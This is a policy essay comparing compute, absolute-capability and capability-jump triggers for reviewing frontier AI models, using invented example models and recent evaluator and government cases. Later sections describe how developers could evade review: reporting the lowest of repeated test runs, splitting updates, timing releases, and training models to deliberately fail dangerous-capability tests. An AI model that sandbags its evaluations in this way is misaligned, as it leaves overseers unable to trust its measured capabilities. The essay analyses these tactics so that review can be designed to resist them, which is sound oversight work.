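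De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk" and points out that developers can bypass it with post-training that uses little compute. Caputo made a similar argument in early 2025, partly on the grounds that leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. That evidence is weaker now, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026. But the objection still holds as long as some large gains come from sources other than pretraining, as they did between GPT-4o and o3.

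Both points are compatible with using compute as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the 2024 paper on the EU's figure, recommends using it this way and advises against relying on compute alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

### The case for a fixed level of capability

An absolute capability threshold measures what people are worried about. If a model can carry out a dangerous attack, it doesn't matter how much compute the developer used or how good the previous version was. This is the best argument for the NSA's benchmark. Rosen welcomes the benchmark, along with closer cooperation with industry, as a step towards managing security risks more systematically.

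De Mooy argues that the government could publish which kinds of capability trigger a review and keep the tests secret. US export rules have worked this way for decades. They set public limits on things such as encryption key length, so companies could work out their obligations, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the model will face review.

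But setting a threshold requires someone to know where the danger begins. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad range. They recommend leaving margins of safety and setting thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

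Once every new model from the leading companies qualifies as a covered frontier model, the designation also no longer helps the government decide which models to examine most closely.

### The case for measuring the jump

A jump trigger requires only a model that has already been reviewed and a decision about how much more capable a newer version can be before it needs a new review. Because nobody has to know the level at which models become dangerous, the trigger keeps working after models pass the known danger levels. It can also prompt a broad review that finds dangers nobody had set a threshold for.

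Abraham and Bucknall's capability trigger, in *Silent Updates*, is the clearest proposal to put a jump trigger into regulation. Raman and colleagues support relative measurement more generally. They recommend comparing a model with an appropriate "base case" to decide whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial. The base case could be an earlier model, but it could also be the tools people already have, as in an uplift study that compares AI with the internet alone.

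A jump trigger misses small but dangerous gains, and it can't be applied to a company's first model, which has no earlier version to compare with. It is also the hardest of the three for a regulator to check, because the developer may have changed its tools since the last review or deleted the old model.

### Four models, three rules

Suppose a compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, an absolute threshold is 60 points on the invented company's hacking test, and a jump trigger is 10 points above the last reviewed model. Four companies each prepare a release.

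| Model | Training compute | Reference score | New score | Compute threshold | Absolute threshold | Jump trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: large gain, little new compute | 6.2 × 10²⁵, up from 6 × 10²⁵ | 35 | 53 | No | No | **Yes** |
| F: much more compute, small gain | 2 × 10²⁶, up from 5 × 10²⁵ | 40 | 43 | **Yes** | No | No |
| G: small gain across a dangerous line | 8.4 × 10²⁵, up from 8 × 10²⁵ | 56 | 61 | No | **Yes** | No |
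| H: strong first model | 7 × 10²⁵ | None | 72 | No | **Yes** | No answer |

Each model triggers exactly one rule. E gained 18 points from post-training that added about 3% to its compute. The same change made by another company to an open-weight model would also fall far below the EU's one-third threshold. E is not yet dangerous by this test, but a review of a model that scored 35 is a poor guide to one that scores 53.

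F used four times as much compute as its predecessor and scored 3 points higher on the hacking test. The compute threshold may have triggered an unnecessary review, but it may also have been useful, because the hacking test would not reveal a jump in biology capabilities. A short set of tests for other dangerous capabilities could check for such jumps with less work than a full review.

Model G shows the standard failure of a jump trigger with a fixed step. The combined rule would have caught it, because that rule's limit shrinks as the reference model gets closer to the danger level and is always a quarter of the remaining distance. The reference model was 4 points below the danger level, so the limit would have been 1 point, and G's gain of 5 points would have started a review.

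H is the most dangerous of the four by this test, and a jump trigger can't be applied to it. A simple remedy is to require a full review of any model whose developer has no earlier reviewed model to compare it with. That rule needs a lower limit so that it doesn't cover every student project, and a compute threshold is a practical one.

Training each of the four models took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's compute threshold would have covered them all. It would also have covered the three predecessors, and it could not have helped anyone decide which of the new versions needed a new review.

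### Combining the three in layers

In a *layered scheme*, compute determines which developers and models the rules cover, a capability jump determines when a new review is required, and the absolute capability level determines which safeguards apply.

When a government combines the three rules, their order and thresholds matter. Suppose it sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies the other two rules only to models above it. E, G and H fall below the threshold. F is above it, but its score triggers neither of the other rules, so the government reviews none of the four models.

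With the entrance at 10²⁵, the shrinking limit near the danger level and a full review for every first model, the results are much better:

| Model | Covered? | New full review? | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Yes | Yes, for an 18-point gain | Not yet |
| F | Yes | No, only the routine tests | No |
| G | Yes | Yes, because the limit is 1 point | Yes |
| H | Yes | Yes, as a first model | Yes |

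The second and third layers can share one set of tests, since both use the new model's score. The main extra work is running the reference model again.

Applying the two tests in sequence also compounds their errors. If the compute threshold covers 90% of the models that need review and the jump trigger catches 80% of those, the scheme catches only 72%. The compute threshold should therefore err toward including too many models, because the jump trigger is never applied to the ones it misses. A government could also keep the power to designate models below the threshold, as the Commission has. Or the rules could cover companies instead of models, so that once a company has trained one model above the threshold, they apply to everything it releases, including small distilled models.

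De Mooy proposes a broader version. Besides the initial screen, it would test for dangerous capabilities, detect material changes after training, and consider how the developer releases the model and how widely people use it. It would also include incident reports and a power to update the criteria. This would catch more than three layers would, but every addition creates another definition to dispute. Nolan reports that smaller developers already worry that federal rules will favour the large companies that helped to shape them.

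None of the three triggers fully covers groups of AI agents that work together, and De Mooy considers such groups a blind spot in current laws. The danger may depend on which agents can call on others and what tools they share, but the rules apply to one model at a time. A company can reduce this problem by testing its complete product, though customers also build their own systems from several companies' models.

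The EU already has most of a layered scheme. It uses compute to decide which models the rules cover and material changes to decide when to reassess them. The Code also requires developers to set risk tiers and describe the safeguards for each. The second layer has a reference model but doesn't specify how large a jump requires a new assessment. California has compute and revenue thresholds for the first layer but lets each company decide when to reassess its models.

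Either government could strengthen that middle layer without giving up its compute threshold. The EU could publish guidance on how large a measured gain must be to count as material for each danger. California could require companies to name the reference model, the tests and the size of gain they use to decide whether a version is "substantially modified". The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only to consider which models and developers the law covers, not which modifications need a new report.

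## Who measures, what a tripped trigger starts, and how companies might avoid tripping it

Under both California's law and the EU's Code, the developer judges whether a new version has changed enough to need a new report. The developer usually takes the measurements too. It knows its own models best, but it also bears the consequences of the result, which may range from publishing a notice to withdrawing a product.

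### Developers that test their own models

A developer can begin testing while a model is still in training, and it has the weights, the old reference model and copies without safety training. But outsiders see only the evidence it chooses to share. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion about automated research on the report's evidence alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, persuaded it.

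Anthropic had also relied on non-public material, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw some of this material but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow cases. One is when the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic itself considers the report "significantly redacted". GovAI concluded that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework".

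### What outside evaluators have had to work with

METR's access has varied widely between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope, so METR was in effect reviewing a range of models approved in advance. METR warned that its practices at the time would not be adequate if a developer tried to game the review.

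Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The assessment covered one month.

A check before a release can be much less thorough. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR therefore mostly interpreted the developer's measurements instead of taking its own. It was not paid for the work. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

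By October, Anthropic had given six METR employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and names two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are especially important for a jump trigger because the next evaluator has to run the same comparison.

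### The terms of METR's November assessment

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, published on November 5, took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

Besides benchmark scores for internal models, METR saw figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each domain, and forecasts for a future model. An evaluator who knows what the next model will probably score can warn of a jump before it happens, which an outsider with access to only the public model can't do.

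In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but not most of its best evidence, so it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. That matters because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz thinks the public version contains only the part of the case that METR was free to make, and that the full case is stronger. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them as necessary for getting the assessment at all.

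Earlier redactions seem to have harmed readers' understanding less. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR withheld details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions or tone, and that it was reasonable for the company to review a public document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". A review that decides whether a company may release a model would be formal oversight, so whoever makes the decision should at least see the unredacted version.

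### Eleven-week reviews and six-week release cycles

Publication dates suggest that evaluators can keep up with model releases when they do quick checks, but not when they do deep reviews. METR published its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date of the models it assessed. By then, Anthropic had published system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The report on the four-company pilot came out about nine weeks after the assessment ended.

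Suppose a company releases a model every six weeks, and each release gets a review as large as METR's eleven-week assessment. Each review would take about 27 weeks of one person's work, so the company's releases would keep nearly five people busy all year. METR lists five developers with which it has piloted risk assessments, and reviewing all five at this pace would take about 23 people. Evaluators could probably hire that many in time. A harder problem to fix is that each review would end about five weeks after the next model came out.

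These figures are only a rough guide, because METR was studying the company's rate of progress rather than one model, and a second review would go faster. But they support using a jump trigger to choose which versions get the deep review. They also show that the first comparison has to be quick enough to fit between two releases, as METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 easily would.

A shortage of evaluators is also a problem. Anthropic argued in February that broader outside review wasn't feasible because there were no well-established organisations to do it. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, and by October the company was working with three.

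### Government testers

A government institute can spend longer on a test than the schedule for a single release allows, as AISI did with Zero Energy. Government testers don't depend on a developer for income, though they may still need its cooperation to test a model before release.

In the United States, the director of the NSA sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Agreements restrict these centres' outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision.

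The extra step would take time and money. The Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have government contracts, technical staff and secure buildings. The step would still use part of the 30 days that the government may have with a model. If the assessors tested only the models with the largest gains, they would have more time for each.

### Six consequences, from a notice to a withdrawal

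A measured jump is enough by itself to justify a notice, a quick screening or a full assessment. Limits on release, delays and withdrawals should depend on what the review finds. The recent cases do not follow this order, and none of them was triggered by a fixed rule about jump size.

| Consequence | Case | What set it off | Did a measured jump play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Anthropic's statement that it had met its automated research threshold, November 2026 | The rate of progress and expectations for future models | Indirectly, through the rate |
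| Quick screening | Automated tests of Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | A planned release | No, Anthropic had judged the gain too small to require testing |
| Full assessment | METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | An invitation from Anthropic | No, but METR measured the rate of progress |
| Limited release | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's hacking skills | Probably, but under no fixed rule |
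| Delay | Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | A decision to improve security and alignment first | No, the company had not trained the model yet |
| Withdrawal | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A reported way around the safeguards | No |

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is the closest example of a jump trigger in practice. But Anthropic might have limited the release even if the previous model had been almost as capable, because its stated reason was what Mythos Preview could do.

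### The six-week delay of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific security incident or concern led to the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims are to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows human values and intentions.

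News reports partly confused this delay with a separate decision about releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay in releasing a finished model, but Ortutay and Lotz both report that the delay applies to pretraining. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and the passage CyberScoop quotes gives no end date for that pause. In that passage, Amodei explained that the company's *misuse classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

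The release pause is more relevant to capability jumps than the training delay is. Safeguards that were good enough for one model were not enough for a stronger one, which is the situation a jump trigger is meant to detect. Amodei did not say how much stronger the new models were or whether a particular measurement led to the pause.

Delaying a model's pretraining is the only consequence on the list that ensures nobody can steal or misuse the model in the meantime, because it doesn't exist yet. A company could build this into a jump trigger by postponing the next model's training whenever the current model shows a very large gain.

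Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although many things can move a share price in one day.

### The 18-day suspension of June 2026

The most severe consequence so far came with almost no review. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Within about 24 hours, on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

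Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days, or De Mooy's 19 if both the first and last days count. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the jailbreak.

The government was reacting to a weakness in the safeguards, which a jump trigger would not have detected because such a weakness can appear without any change in what a model can do. The order's legal basis is uncertain, because the export rules may not cover a foreigner who uses a model that stays on American servers. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

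Rasser argues for a new agency with legal power to review such claims and impose proportionate remedies. The industry could capture this agency, or politicians could misuse it. Rasser replies that the June order already let one company's unverified claim decide what happened to another company's product. That is a good argument for a standard process, but a new agency still might not be independent. It would need its own testers and budget, which Rasser's proposal includes.

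Just before the June order, Amodei had called for stronger government powers to require testing and to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The order reversed a release without the testing he had called for.

### Why costly consequences discourage honest measurement

Anthropic argued that its own earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold. As GovAI explains, reaching one would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A jump trigger creates the same incentive, because if a 10-point gain means months of delay, staff have a strong reason to find a gain of only 9 points.

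A company may be able to avoid tripping a trigger without falsifying anything. Suppose the trigger is a 10-point gain, a new model is really 11 points better, and each measurement of the gain has a standard error of 3 points. A single test will show a gain below 10 about 37% of the time. If the company runs the test three times and reports only the lowest result, the chance rises to about 75%. A test plan written beforehand prevents this, as long as somebody outside the company has a copy.

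There is no public evidence that Anthropic or another developer has done this. But in August, Anthropic stated more confidently in its public report than in its private one that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between the reports shows that wording can matter a lot when a result is close to a threshold, but it doesn't prove a motive.

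One remedy is to make the first consequence mild. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a company that reached the automated research threshold had to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which the policy describes as "no hard commitments". Anthropic declared in November that it had met a later version of this threshold. This fits the theory that companies are more willing to admit reaching a threshold when the consequences are milder. But METR had published its own estimate five days earlier, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had other reasons to be open.

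The objection is that a consequence that places no burden on the company doesn't protect anyone. GovAI was concerned that without the old promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A two-stage review is a reasonable compromise. A small gain leads to a few days of extra tests, and only bad results on those tests lead to limits or delays. The company then has less to lose from reporting the gain, though it still has a reason to choose easy tests for the second stage.

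### Using a stronger model internally before anyone reviews it

Companies have used models internally before release, as Anthropic did with Model 2. This is often a normal part of development rather than a way to avoid a review. But if a trigger depends on release, staff can use a much stronger model for months before the company has to compare it with the last reviewed one, and by then the model may already have helped build its successor.

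The remedy is to run the comparison when internal use begins. Anthropic has moved in this direction by delaying the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It is also trying a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using that model in research to make future models more capable.

This waiting period resembles a jump trigger because any advance beyond what the company considers the current frontier starts it automatically. Two weeks is long enough to compare two models on automated tests, but a comprehensive assessment took Anthropic about a month under its old policy. The wait also covers only one kind of internal use, and Lotz does not report who decides whether a model advances the frontier.

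The main objection is that waiting slows a company down in a close race. If it trains a new frontier model every six weeks, a two-week wait takes up a third of each cycle. Its researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company loses less than that. But a company that waits alone still gives its competitors an advantage, which is one reason Amodei wants a law to set speed limits for everyone.

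### Splitting, timing and tuning

A company might split a large update into several small ones to avoid tripping the trigger. This is so far only a concern, and the tactic fails if the company has to compare each version with the last fully reviewed model.

Companies might also time releases to avoid a rate trigger, but ordinary delays can have the same effect. If Anthropic had released the same Mythos Preview model six weeks later, its measured rate of progress would have been 2.03 times the baseline instead of 2.66. The 2026 pause on releases could therefore make Anthropic's public progress look slower than its internal progress. Dating each model from the start of internal use would fix this, but outsiders would need an auditor to confirm that date.

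Companies might also tune their models to known tests. They normally want high scores, and tuning for them can hide a later jump by inflating the reference score. METR has suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. To avoid a trigger directly, a company would have to lower the new model's scores on dangerous tasks, for example by training it to fail well-known hacking exercises while it stays good at similar work. The result would look much like a model that underperforms on its own, and the same checks could reveal it.

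Undisclosed tests make it harder for a company to train its model to fail on purpose, because the company has not seen the tasks. But then the company cannot predict whether its model will pass, and outsiders cannot check whether the tests are any good. The tests may also stay secret for only one round, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to read the evaluator's prompts. Evaluators could keep some tasks in reserve. They could also run the model on separate hardware, but companies may be unwilling to let the weights leave their buildings.

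### Audits and reports from staff

Embedded evaluators can check what a remote tester cannot, such as the date internal use began or whether staff ran a test more than once. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes them among five principles for legislation. Anthropic's current arrangement is voluntary, and the company can redact the findings. A legal requirement would be stronger because a company could not end the access after an unwelcome result. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the redacted evidence from Anthropic. Lawmakers would then see it, though Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors would be a reason to keep it out of the public record.

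Giving outsiders deep access also creates new targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Evaluators who work on an AI company's own equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does, have less need to take secrets away.

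Employees may notice attempts to avoid the trigger before any auditor does. Anthropic's policy gives them an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations, and staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted Risk Reports, so they could compare the public claims with the private ones. But reports made through an internal channel go to the same company that a delay would hurt. A channel to a regulator would avoid that problem, but a regulator can act on a report only if the rule is more precise than "significantly more capable".
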